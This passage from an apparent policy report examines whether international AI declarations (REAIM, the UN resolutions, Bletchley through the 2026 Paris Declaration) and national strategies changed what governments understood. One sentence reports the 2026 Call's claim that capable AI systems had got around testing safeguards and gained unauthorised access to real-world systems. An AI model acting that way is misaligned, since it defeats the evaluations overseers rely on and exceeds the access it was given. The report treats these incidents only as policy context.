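The proposal failed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and the Russian and US governments understand the technology well enough to build it, so more learning would hardly have changed the result.

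### From REAIM to the General Assembly

The clearest institutional result of REAIM is a United Nations resolution. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsored it. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* describes the resolution as building on awareness that initiatives outside the UN had prompted. UNIDIR helped to run one of those initiatives, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the two countries' role in both the summits and the resolution, and the order of events, support its account.

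The resolution gave more governments a reason to form a position on military AI. The Secretary-General asked all member states, including those REAIM had never invited, to submit their views by a deadline, and published a report based on the replies in 2025. Pathways then took note of the report, "particularly States' contributions".

It is harder to show that REAIM's participants were more likely to reply. Afina seldom names the countries at the consultations, so we cannot simply match them with the submissions. Even a match would be ambiguous, because a government with a military AI policy has more to say at a consultation and more to send to the UN. UNIDIR also published a briefing note to help states with their replies, so similar wording in two submissions could come from the note rather than from a summit.

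The votes are easier to check, but they do not distinguish REAIM participants from other states. A second resolution, in 2025, called for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. It passed with 167 votes in favour, 5 against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and 5 abstentions (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia). None of the 45 endorsers of Pathways voted against or abstained, but at least 122 of the states that voted in favour have not endorsed Pathways.

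The American vote is more informative. The United States had endorsed the first two REAIM texts and led a declaration of its own, but it then opposed a resolution that mainly asked states to keep talking. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States also joined Russia in opposing a separate resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The American position changed between 2024 and 2025 because a new government had different goals, not because officials forgot what they knew about military AI. The Pentagon may well retain that expertise, but the votes no longer reflect whatever officials learned in The Hague or Seoul.

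The nuclear resolution divided REAIM's supporters too. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, voted against it or abstained. All three later endorsed Pathways, which does not mention nuclear weapons, and France and Pakistan had co-hosted consultations in 2025. Long-standing nuclear policy mattered more to these three states, and to the Latin American states on the other side of the issue, than anything they heard about AI.

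UNIDIR has since begun to set up more permanent bodies. In the summer of 2026 it opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five major nuclear powers, and in October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). A standing body could keep the records that officials leave behind when they change posts, and ask the same officials the same questions every year. UNIDIR's director was vague about what the forum will do.

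## Declarations on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Nine months after the first REAIM summit, the British government held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Governments have endorsed five more major declarations since then, some about frontier AI and some about AI more generally. In 2025 the REAIM hosts asked other governments what the REAIM texts had changed, but the hosts of these summits do not seem to have done the same. Any account of what officials learned therefore has to rely on less direct evidence, such as changes in wording, the scientific work that summits commissioned, and the dates of national policies.

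### Six declarations in three years

The UK government's list for Bletchley has 28 countries and the EU. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives 27 states and the EU, perhaps because it leaves out the host. On the second day, ten of these countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss testing new models. China is not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

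The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU backed a ministerial statement the next day, so the number of signatories given for Seoul depends on which text a writer means. Companies also made safety commitments in Seoul. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford policy memo, that the companies were to present their risk management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris.

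France widened the agenda for that summit, in February 2025, to subjects such as the future of work and culture. India's summit a year later was mainly about access to AI. Its New Delhi Declaration has the most endorsers of the six, but the usual figure of 88 is out of date. According to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), more than 80 countries signed at first, and 91 parties, some of them international organisations, eventually accepted the text. The parties include Russia, the United States and China, which has also promoted an agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

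The last two texts, A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026), returned to the dangers of frontier models and had far fewer endorsers. Only ten of the 20 countries behind the Call had been at Bletchley, and Finland and Norway, which started it, were not among them. Five of the nine governments on the Paris list had been at Bletchley (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom). The other four were Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone. Only four companies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, took part in both the Bletchley testing talks and the Paris Declaration.

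### The wording on four points

The table compares the Bletchley text with the two from 2026, as published by the UK government, the President of the Republic of Finland and the Government of the Netherlands.

| Point | Bletchley, November 2023 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concern about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | "Loss of control" is a named risk, and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down |
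| Testing | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reporting | Not mentioned | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Shared classification and timely information, and possibly a new mechanism for cooperation |
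| Institutions | A network of scientific research on frontier AI safety | Exploring a new international institution to set standards and enable verification | Existing networks |

The 2026 texts are more specific than Bletchley on nearly every point, but the later ones are not always firmer. In the Call, leaders advocated mandatory testing. Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories accepted evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by continuing as before. They also dropped the idea of a new institution.

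The Paris text goes further than the Call in other respects. Developers promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. Someone who drafts a sentence about internal use presumably knows that a model can be dangerous before its release, which Bletchley's general language about safety "across the AI lifecycle" only implied.

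The sentence about internal use in the Paris text may have been written by someone who worked for a company. Nine developers signed the text, and they know far more about training runs than most diplomats do. The finished declaration does not show whether a government or a company proposed the sentence, or whether the officials who cleared it could explain the reason for it.

### Learning, selection and the incidents of 2026

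The later texts hardly refer to the earlier declarations or the scientific work around them, though such references would be expected if officials had learned from that evidence. As examples of groundwork, the Paris signatories cite the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments from Seoul, a G7 meeting in Evian, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September and the Call. They do not mention the Bletchley Declaration, the summits of 2025 and February 2026, or the international scientific report on AI safety that the Bletchley summit commissioned. Because the list gives only examples, the omissions do not prove that nobody used the report, but nothing in the list suggests that anyone did.

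The Call gave a more immediate reason, stating that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In 2023, the Bletchley Declaration had described risks that "may arise" from abilities that nobody fully understood. By September 2026, leaders could cite actual incidents, which probably explains most of the change in tone.

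However, incidents do not explain who signed. The governments of the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, France and Japan could read about the same incidents, yet Stanciuc noted that all six were missing from the Call. The United Kingdom, France and Japan signed in Paris seven weeks later. Their officials are unlikely to have learned much about AI in that time, but changes to the text had made it easier to accept, and France was now the host.

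Part of the explanation is therefore that the signatories were a smaller and more willing group, though half of the Call's supporters had not been at Bletchley. The supporters may already have cared about the subject. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, had said in an earlier speech in Oslo that the government had to think about control, among other matters (the Norwegian government's *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*), so he did not need to negotiate a declaration to reach that view.

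The Call spread partly through text messages between leaders, who could agree to "mandatory" without waiting for a trade ministry or a developer to object. The Paris text had to suit nine companies as well as the governments. The Call may therefore have been firmer because fewer people had a chance to weaken it. If so, the process that led to its firmer wording also gave officials less opportunity to learn.

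### The International AI Safety Report

The summits also produced material that officials could learn from, even if they had not taken part in the negotiations. The most important is the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how the 2023 summit commissioned the report and 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, completed it for the Paris summit of February 2025. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, and a second full edition shortly before the New Delhi summit.

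The 96 included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The panel is a useful way to teach governments. To nominate someone, an official has to find out who in the country knows the subject, much as Dana Vesk had to for her zero draft. The ministry then has a named specialist who followed the report and can explain it. But a ministry could also quickly nominate a well-known professor and never consult them, and nobody seems to have compared governments that consulted their nominees with those that did not.

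Bommasani calls the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but distinguishes synthesis from consensus. The writers selected existing research using their own judgement of its originality, impact and transparency, and did not require peer review. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, run a separate process for researchers to work out what they agree on.

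His model is the IPCC, the UN climate body whose projections Bosetti and colleagues showed to negotiators. Its authors meet repeatedly to seek agreement. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms, each defined as a range of probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. A similar scale for AI risk would make it easier for officials to compare their own beliefs with those of experts.

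The IPCC also requires governments to approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The process is slow, but delegates have to read each sentence and ask the scientists about it. Governments nominated advisers for the AI report but did not have to approve its text. This left the experts free to write what they thought, but officials could have learned a good deal from a line-by-line review.

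### Safety institutes and their network

During the Bletchley summit, Britain launched what it described as the world's first AI safety institute. According to Chambers, a journalist at Technology Record, its task was to test new types of AI and study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its staff are public employees, so a diplomat with a draft declaration can question a colleague who has tested the models instead of relying only on reports.

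*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how international coordination was meant to work as of September 2024. National institutes would test models, summits every six to twelve months would coordinate governments, and the scientific report would inform both. The paper lists the members of the network of institutes as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The same group took part in the Bletchley testing talks.

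The governments that first agreed to form the network of AI safety institutes are all rich. They already had the staff or money to test models and had agreed in 2023 that they wanted to, so their membership is little evidence of what they learned from Bletchley. Kenya joined when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and committed to creating an institute, but stayed outside the network.

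By 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories gave it a role in making test results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. If they do, an official in a country without an institute could look up how a model performed, and would probably learn more from that than from the declaration.

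Most governments still seem to lack this capacity. Almost three years after Bletchley, the Call still asked for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The institutes have built institutional capacity mostly in the governments that needed it least.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's alternative is open to every member state. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies that governments had agreed on in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to have 40 experts and publish an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments can discuss the panel's findings. It is planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

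The panel and the Dialogue together have an advantage over the summits in helping officials learn. Governments that Britain or France never invited can attend the Dialogue, and a fixed annual meeting gives their officials a reason to read the panel's report beforehand. However, almost 200 delegations have little time to question the experts, and many will send an overworked official who also covers many other subjects.

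Bommasani notes that the panel draws on the IPCC, but thought in 2025 that the panel's exact function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might have jeopardized its role. Without American cooperation, the panel could still inform other governments, but it would have a harder time getting information from the companies that build most frontier models.

### The claim that summits raised awareness

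Velasco and colleagues make the boldest claim about the summits' effects. Writing shortly before the 2025 Paris summit, they credit the series with raising awareness of how fast AI was developing and how dangerous advanced systems could be, and with "causing certain countries to prioritize AI governance in their political agendas". They also think that attendance by heads of government encouraged companies to take safety more seriously and strengthened the position of the companies' safety teams.

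Velasco and colleagues do not name the countries whose agendas changed or measure awareness before and after a summit. Their examples are mostly outputs of the summits, such as company commitments, the scientific report, and the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. These examples show that governments and companies acted at the summits, but not whether more officials learned about AI risks. The memo is also a practical guide for decision-makers, and Velasco and colleagues state that it is not academic research.

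Many of the people behind the memo were close to the summits. Representatives of past organisers took part in a workshop that informed it. Bengio, one of its 30 authors, led the scientific report. Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and two others worked for Google DeepMind, which had taken part in the Bletchley testing talks. Duncan Snidal, the soft-law theorist, is also an author. They probably know more about what happened than any outsider, but they had good reason to believe the summits had worked.

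They warn, however, that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in AI safety, and that competing forums could draw attention away from the series. They recommend a small permanent team, technical meetings between summits, and cooperation between the previous, current and next hosts. All three would help with the turnover of officials that states complained about in the REAIM consultations. Charles Martinet, one of the main authors, also belonged to the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which later criticised the 2026 Paris text as too weak.

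Other evidence from the same period suggests the opposite, or at least other causes. On the eve of the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, the University of Oxford (2024) publicised a warning by leading AI experts that world leaders still needed to wake up to the risks. Bengio was also an author of this warning. The two statements are compatible, because leaders may have become more aware but remained too complacent. Still, the experts evidently did not think that Bletchley had done enough to alert them.

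Belfield, who also co-wrote the memo, had offered a different explanation in his own paper. He thought that frontier AI regulation had become government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain within little over a year, and that "profound national security concerns" had driven it. The main fear was that AI would help people build cyberweapons and biological weapons. Governments can form such concerns from intelligence briefings or from using the models. The summits may have helped spread these concerns, but would not have been their origin.

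Dates can help show whether a declaration moved AI up a government's agenda. If it did, the important changes should come after the declaration, and the government should not already have been preparing them.

### The United Kingdom

Britain was already well informed about advanced AI, and had built capacity to work on it, before the Bletchley declaration. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million task force on advanced AI. In June it announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the task force. Hogarth then became chair of the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the task force.

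Hosting the summit may still have taught British officials a great deal, and it gave the government a deadline for turning a temporary task force into a permanent institute. But a government that had already spent £100 million on the subject would probably have created a similar institute within a year or two.

Later British policy has not followed the declarations very closely. In February 2025 the government refused to sign the Paris summit text, and the same week it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It did not join the Call in September 2026, but it signed the Paris Declaration in November. Three days later, the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced closer cooperation on subjects including AI security and international governance.

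Two governments rarely settle an agreement on computing power, defence, security and governance in three days, so a statement that comes three days after a declaration is probably not a result of it. Similarly, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), published by the Lebanese outlet Libnanews after the Paris meeting, reports that the British government wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already said in September that he wanted to use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The plan therefore came before the Paris Declaration, and may well be the reason Britain signed it.

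### Kenya

Kenya is a better test because it did not host the Bletchley summit and had no frontier developer or testing body of its own in 2023. It is a lower-middle-income country and was one of only three African countries at the summit, with Nigeria and Rwanda.

Kenya then joined the network of safety institutes in November 2024 and published a national AI strategy in March 2025. It took part in the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France started with two UN agencies (the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*), and in 2026 it endorsed the REAIM text on military AI. President William Ruto was among the leaders behind the Call in September. Kenya was not on the Paris list in November.

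Joining the network is the step most likely to have come from the summits. The network grew out of them, and Kenya's attendance at Bletchley and its officials' contacts with other members made an invitation more likely. Membership also gave Kenyan officials regular contact with people who test models, which is more valuable than signing another declaration.

Kenya's AI strategy is harder to attribute to Bletchley. The government had appointed a task force on blockchain and AI in 2018, five years before Bletchley, and the task force reported in 2019. While Kenya was working on its strategy, Nairobi hosted a REAIM consultation in June 2024, and the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy that July. ChatGPT had also reached Kenya. Given this much interest in AI, the government would probably have written a strategy without Bletchley, though perhaps with less about safety.

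Kenya's record therefore gives some support to the claim by Velasco and colleagues, mainly on institutional capacity. The support would be stronger if a similar country that was not invited to Bletchley had done much less, but Ghana was not invited and also has an AI strategy.

### The United States

American policy was ahead of the declarations from the start. The Lowy Institute notes that President Biden signed an executive order on AI only a couple of days before Bletchley, and thinks this "effectively pre-empted" the summit. According to Belfield, the order required companies to notify the government before training the largest models, report on their security and share safety test results. The Bletchley signatories only encouraged "context-appropriate transparency". Their declaration was so much less specific than the order that American officials had little to learn from it.

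The summit may have affected the timing. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were about to travel to Britain, and governments like to have something to announce at summits. The United States also announced its own safety institute that week. But such a deadline only speeds up work that officials are already doing.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three weeks later the United States declined to sign the declaration in Paris. Bommasani contrasts two vice presidents to show how closely the summits depend on politics. In 2023 Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. In Paris, J.D. Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety.

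The refusal in Paris and the endorsement in New Delhi are a more useful comparison because the same administration made both decisions. Its officials probably did not learn anything between February 2025 and February 2026 that made declarations attractive to them. The New Delhi text was about spreading the benefits of AI, which suited the American message about opportunity, and Washington wanted India as a partner. By November, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) was reporting another joint text, on protecting the supply of critical technology amid competition with China.

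In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting on AI safety. The United States did not sign, but its delegation heard the same discussion as the signatories.

Some American capacity outlasted the change of policy. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its mission, but did not close it. The government retained more of its knowledge about testing models through this staffed office than through any declaration it had endorsed.

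### Display, deadlines and shared evidence

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark agreement". The Lowy Institute called it a jumble of platitudes that added nothing to the OECD and UNESCO texts and created no new mechanism. The institute was more hopeful about the testing talks, provided that governments acted quickly and the companies really cooperated. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA similarly thought the Paris Declaration was too weak in 2026, and that the signatories had not agreed on any shared limits for risk.

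The usual defence of summits is that they set deadlines. Velasco and colleagues cite the companies that promised in Seoul to present their risk frameworks in Paris. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, in the days around the Paris summit, and this timing is hard to explain without the deadline. However, the deadline applied to companies. Officials had new documents to read but no duty to read them, and the French hosts had by then moved the discussion to other subjects.

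Summits serve as deadlines for governments too, as the British and American institutes show, but this mostly affects when governments act. It improves understanding only if preparing for a summit makes officials study the subject, and ministers who need an announcement quickly may prefer one that requires no study.

The shared evidence base is the better answer to the critics. Without a summit, governments might not have paid for a scientific report on frontier AI in 2023, and the platitudes in the declaration do not make that report less useful. The report also makes it possible to check whether officials learn, because later texts and national strategies could cite it. The Lowy Institute was probably right about the Bletchley text but too quick to judge the summit by it.

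The signatories of the Paris Declaration want "tangible and immediate results", but they set no date for the common evaluation framework or the public repository. Critics have said less about this weakness. The Bletchley signatories, by contrast, agreed to meet again in 2024, and the companies in Seoul knew when their frameworks were due. Britain's G20 presidency may provide a date for the Paris plans.

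## What national strategies, laws and parliamentary records show

The histories of Britain, Kenya and the United States are hard to interpret partly because there are only three of them. Dozens of governments have published AI strategies or passed AI laws, and parliaments and the United Nations keep records of who raised the subject and when. Researchers can use these documents to compare many countries, although the documents don't directly show what any official knew.

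### What 74 national strategies have in common

In the most recent large comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for AI strategies in 205 countries. They found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025 and another 30 were writing one. They excluded documents they could not obtain, 11 that were not in English, and strategies for a single sector, such as defence. Counting updated versions separately, they had 74 national strategies, which they also compared with regional strategies from the African Union (AU), the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

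The researchers read the strategies once to list recurring goals, approaches and principles. They then reread the strategies and marked each item as present or absent, keeping the passage that justified each decision. Under this method, a passing remark about research counts the same as a funded research programme.

| Element | Strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
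| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 35 strategies include respect for human dignity or a commitment to diversity and inclusion. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation or focus on laws and regulation.

The strategies are clearly similar, but it is less clear that they have become more similar. Faveri and Bhasin define convergence as becoming more alike over time, yet they found that building capacity and becoming an AI leader were common goals in every year. Their charts show how many strategies include each element, not what percentage do, so 2019 stands out simply because governments published 18 of the 74 strategies that year. They acknowledge this problem but think some years have too few strategies for percentages to be meaningful.

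Declarations cannot be the main reason governments write AI strategies. Canada, China and Finland published theirs in 2017, two years before the OECD Principles. Of the 95 countries that now have a strategy, 68 had one by the end of 2022, before any of the declarations on military or frontier AI existed.

Declarations may have had more influence on what governments put in their strategies. Explainability and reliability became noticeably more common in the strategies after 2020. The number of documents probably does not explain this, since 35 of the strategies date from 2020 or earlier and 39 from later years. Both ideas are close to headings in the OECD Principles, and the timing is consistent with officials having taken them from there. It is equally consistent with officials having taken them from researchers, companies or the EU's expert group on AI, all of whom were using similar language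 in 2019.

Faveri and Bhasin suggest several reasons for the similarities, such as governments copying early strategies or learning from them, but say the causes remain underexplored. They also warn that independent responses to the same problem can look like influence. General language is especially poor evidence of influence. Natorski finds that international texts routinely describe AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a source of both opportunities and risks. A national strategy that does the same could have taken this language from any of these texts or from press coverage.

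Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing" because 68 strategies mention ethics but only 23 have human rights as a goal. This may be decoupling, but confirming it would require comparing the strategies with what governments did. A country could leave human rights out of its AI strategy because its constitution already protects them. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, points out that ethical vocabulary can influence practice, but that its presence in a strategy is not evidence that people affected by AI can influence decisions. For a similar reason, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, treats published strategies as a sign of intent, not progress.

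### The OECD Principles

The OECD Principles of May 2019 are among the oldest AI declarations, so they have had longer than most to affect national policy. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British-funded research programme K4DD, summarises the five principles as inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability.

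The OECD tracks adoption through an online observatory, which according to Faveri and Bhasin lists more than 1,000 policy initiatives from over 70 jurisdictions. Governments supply much of the information. This is a modest reporting duty, like the one that sent Dana Vesk, the invented diplomat, back to her four ministries. An official who has to update a country's entry may well learn what the rest of the government is doing. But the observatory only catalogues policies and does not show which of them a government would have adopted anyway.

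Definitions are much better evidence of influence, because two governments are unlikely to write the same long sentence independently. The 2019 OECD text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, uses almost the same words. K4DD reports that all OECD members and eight other countries have adopted the OECD definition.

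The EU AI Act is an even clearer case because its definition of AI changed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, and the final Act of 2024 follows the revised version closely. The OECD's non-binding definition therefore helped determine which products the Act covers.

Legislators have good reasons to copy a definition that their trading partners use, and they can do so without learning anything from it or knowing exactly what it covers. Under both the OECD and EU definitions, an AI system "infers" how to produce its outputs. An official who understood this could say whether a spreadsheet formula or a simple statistical forecast qualifies as AI. The European Commission had to publish guidelines on such questions in February 2025, after the AI Act had become law. In this case, officials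 learned what the words meant when they had to apply them, much as the Green Climate Fund's board did with its mission.

It is also difficult to compare countries that adopted the Principles with those that did not. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the Principles, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them. China and India are G20 members that have not signed up to the OECD version, but it would be wrong to treat them as unaffected by it.

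### The UNESCO Recommendation and readiness assessments

UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. K4DD calls UNESCO "unquestionably the most influential actor" among the international organisations working on AI, partly because so many governments have adopted the text. But because every member adopted it, we can't learn anything about a particular member from its adoption, and there are hardly any non-adopting countries to compare members with. The Recommendation also covers subjects from surveillance to the environment, so almost any national AI policy will match some part of it.

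UNESCO's readiness assessments are more useful for finding out whether governments learn. UNESCO carries them out with the government concerned and national bodies that work on technology. The questions cover a country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. To answer them, someone has to establish which laws already apply to AI, which office is responsible for it and how many people have the relevant training. Each assessment leads to a published report with recommendations.

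Vesk had to answer similar questions when the zero draft reached her. In an assessment, officials have more time than in a negotiation, do not have to defend a position, and produce a document their successors can read. Of the four kinds of understanding, an assessment should mainly improve institutional capacity, because it shows what the government lacks, but it does not necessarily teach anyone how AI models fail.

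A ministry probably learns a good deal if its own staff collect the answers and argue about them with other departments, but it may learn little if a consultant writes the report and a minister launches it. The published report will look much the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask for minutes, drafts and attendance lists to tell them apart.

Chile is the best-known success. It was among the first countries to complete an assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presented both as following from its Recommendation. The assessment did come first, and it had called for an update. But Chile already had an AI policy from 2021, and the bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does. UNESCO may have persuaded the government to act, with much of the design coming from the EU.

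There is also a selection effect, because governments have to agree to an assessment. A ministry that invites outsiders to list its weaknesses is probably already planning to address them. Tran's review suggests a stricter test than whether a new policy follows. It proposes that institutions can learn collectively if they retain knowledge, pass it on, protect those who challenge decisions, have the authority to correct mistakes and keep alternatives open. A readiness assessment can help with the first two, but a government's ability to correct mistakes becomes clear only after it has made one.

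### Regional texts in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Africa

Ministers and senior officials from about 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, a week before Bletchley. Chile, UNESCO and the development bank CAF organised the meeting. The declaration supported the ethical use of AI in line with UNESCO's Recommendation, and set up a working group to prepare a regional council on AI. Governments met again in Montevideo a year later and agreed on a roadmap for joint work. Brazil and Chile were the only countries from the region at Bletchley, so many officials had a better chance to take part in the regional process.

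Several national measures followed the Santiago Declaration. Besides Chile's new policy and bill, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and Colombia adopted a new AI policy in February 2025. All three countries were building on earlier work. Colombia had an AI policy by 2019, and Brazil had a strategy by 2021. Brazilian senators introduced their bill in May 2023, five months before the declaration, and Peru passed an AI law that July.

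Costa Rica published its first AI strategy in October 2024, and Stanford HAI lists it among the countries with new frameworks. The timing is consistent with the Santiago Declaration having had some influence, but legislators were evidently aware of AI before then. Members of Costa Rica's congress had introduced an AI bill in 2023, before the declaration, and had used ChatGPT to draft it.

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Southeast Asian digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, is voluntary and mainly for companies. It closely follows a framework that Singapore first published in 2019, so it contained little new for Singapore's officials, though officials elsewhere could learn from Singapore's experience. Singapore, Indonesia, Viet Nam, Thailand and Malaysia already had national AI strategies or roadmaps when the guide came out.

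Malaysia published national guidelines on AI ethics seven months after the ASEAN guide and opened a national AI office that December. The guidelines' seven principles had already appeared in Malaysia's earlier roadmap, so they may not have come from the guide. Viet Nam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, although the guide had recommended a voluntary approach. Its officials may have learned from ASEAN's discussions and still disagreed with the conclusion.

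Faveri and Bhasin make a stronger claim about Africa, where they conclude that the AU's strategy has been an effective template, perhaps because governments with little AI expertise of their own relied on it. The strategy matches its members' national strategies more closely than the other two regional texts match theirs, and it lacks only two of the national goals.

The dates make it doubtful that most of these African countries modelled their strategies on the AU's. The AU adopted its strategy in July 2024, after Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2021) and Rwanda (2023) had published theirs. The AU's drafters could have drawn on those three, but not the reverse. Nigeria published a draft in August 2024, only weeks after the AU, and must have written most of it earlier. Kenya's strategy, published in March 2025, is more likely to have drawn on the AU's. But Faveri and Bhasin's example is Kenya's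 ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub, which is weak evidence of AU influence because 59 of the 74 strategies from around the world have some version of that goal.

African governments also had help from some of the same outside advisers. For example, the German development agency GIZ and the think tank The Future Society worked on both Ghana's and Rwanda's strategies. Stanford HAI attributes some of the recent growth in the number of national strategies to technical assistance, international cooperation and the spread of policies between countries. Shared advisers could make national strategies resemble each other and the AU's strategy even if no one consulted the AU's text.

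The EU comparison has the same timing problem, because the EU's current strategy dates from 2025, after most of its members had written theirs. The Nordic-Baltic text is presumably the declaration that the region's ministers signed in May 2018. If so, it is the only one of the three that came before most of the national strategies, yet they match it only in part. Faveri and Bhasin describe it as closer to a declaration of values than a framework for action, with shared ethical commitments but different goals and methods. Their study therefore offers little evidence that a regional text makes national strategies similar.

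### Parliaments and laws

Counts of AI mentions in parliament should better capture sudden changes in attention, since a member can ask a question the week after a summit. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has the latest global count, which covers 73 countries, Hong Kong and Macao. AI came up in 1,889 legislative sessions in 2024, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023, and the total has grown more than ninefold since 2016. The 2026 edition counts laws in the G20 instead of mentions.

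Each session that mentions AI counts once, whether it included a three-hour debate on AI or a single aside about chatbots. Parliaments also differ in how often they meet and how they publish their records. The figures roughly measure politicians' awareness of AI as an issue, but not their factual knowledge of it.

Spain had the most sessions in 2024 (314), followed by Ireland (145) and Australia (123), and all three countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. This is weak evidence that the declaration had an influence, because there is a selection effect: Spanish and Irish politicians were talking about AI long before Bletchley. Of the sessions held from 2016 to 2024, 886 of Spain's 1,200 and 514 of Ireland's 659 took place before 2024.

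An earlier edition allows a rough check on whether parliaments discussed AI more after their countries adopted the OECD Principles. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada all adopted them in 2019. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mentions of AI and machine learning rose in the US Congress and the UK Parliament in 2020 but fell in Canada's parliament. The pandemic disrupted parliaments that year, so the fall in Canada may mean little, but the figures show no common increase.

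Annual totals cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, from that of the 2023 declarations. The rise from 2023 to 2024 came after both, but in 2024 the EU also passed the AI Act and many countries worried about AI-generated material in elections. Monthly counts would show whether mentions jump in the weeks after a declaration.

Stanford HAI's 2025 report also finds that countries whose parliaments discuss AI more tend to pass more AI laws, with exceptions such as Belgium and Portugal. Endorsing a declaration is a poor predictor of how many AI laws a country passes. The United States, China and India all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the 2026 report counts 25 AI-related laws in the United States from 2016 to 2025, the most in the G20, and one each in China and India. The number of laws is a crude measure, because a large law counts the same as a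 small one and China regulates AI mostly through administrative rules.

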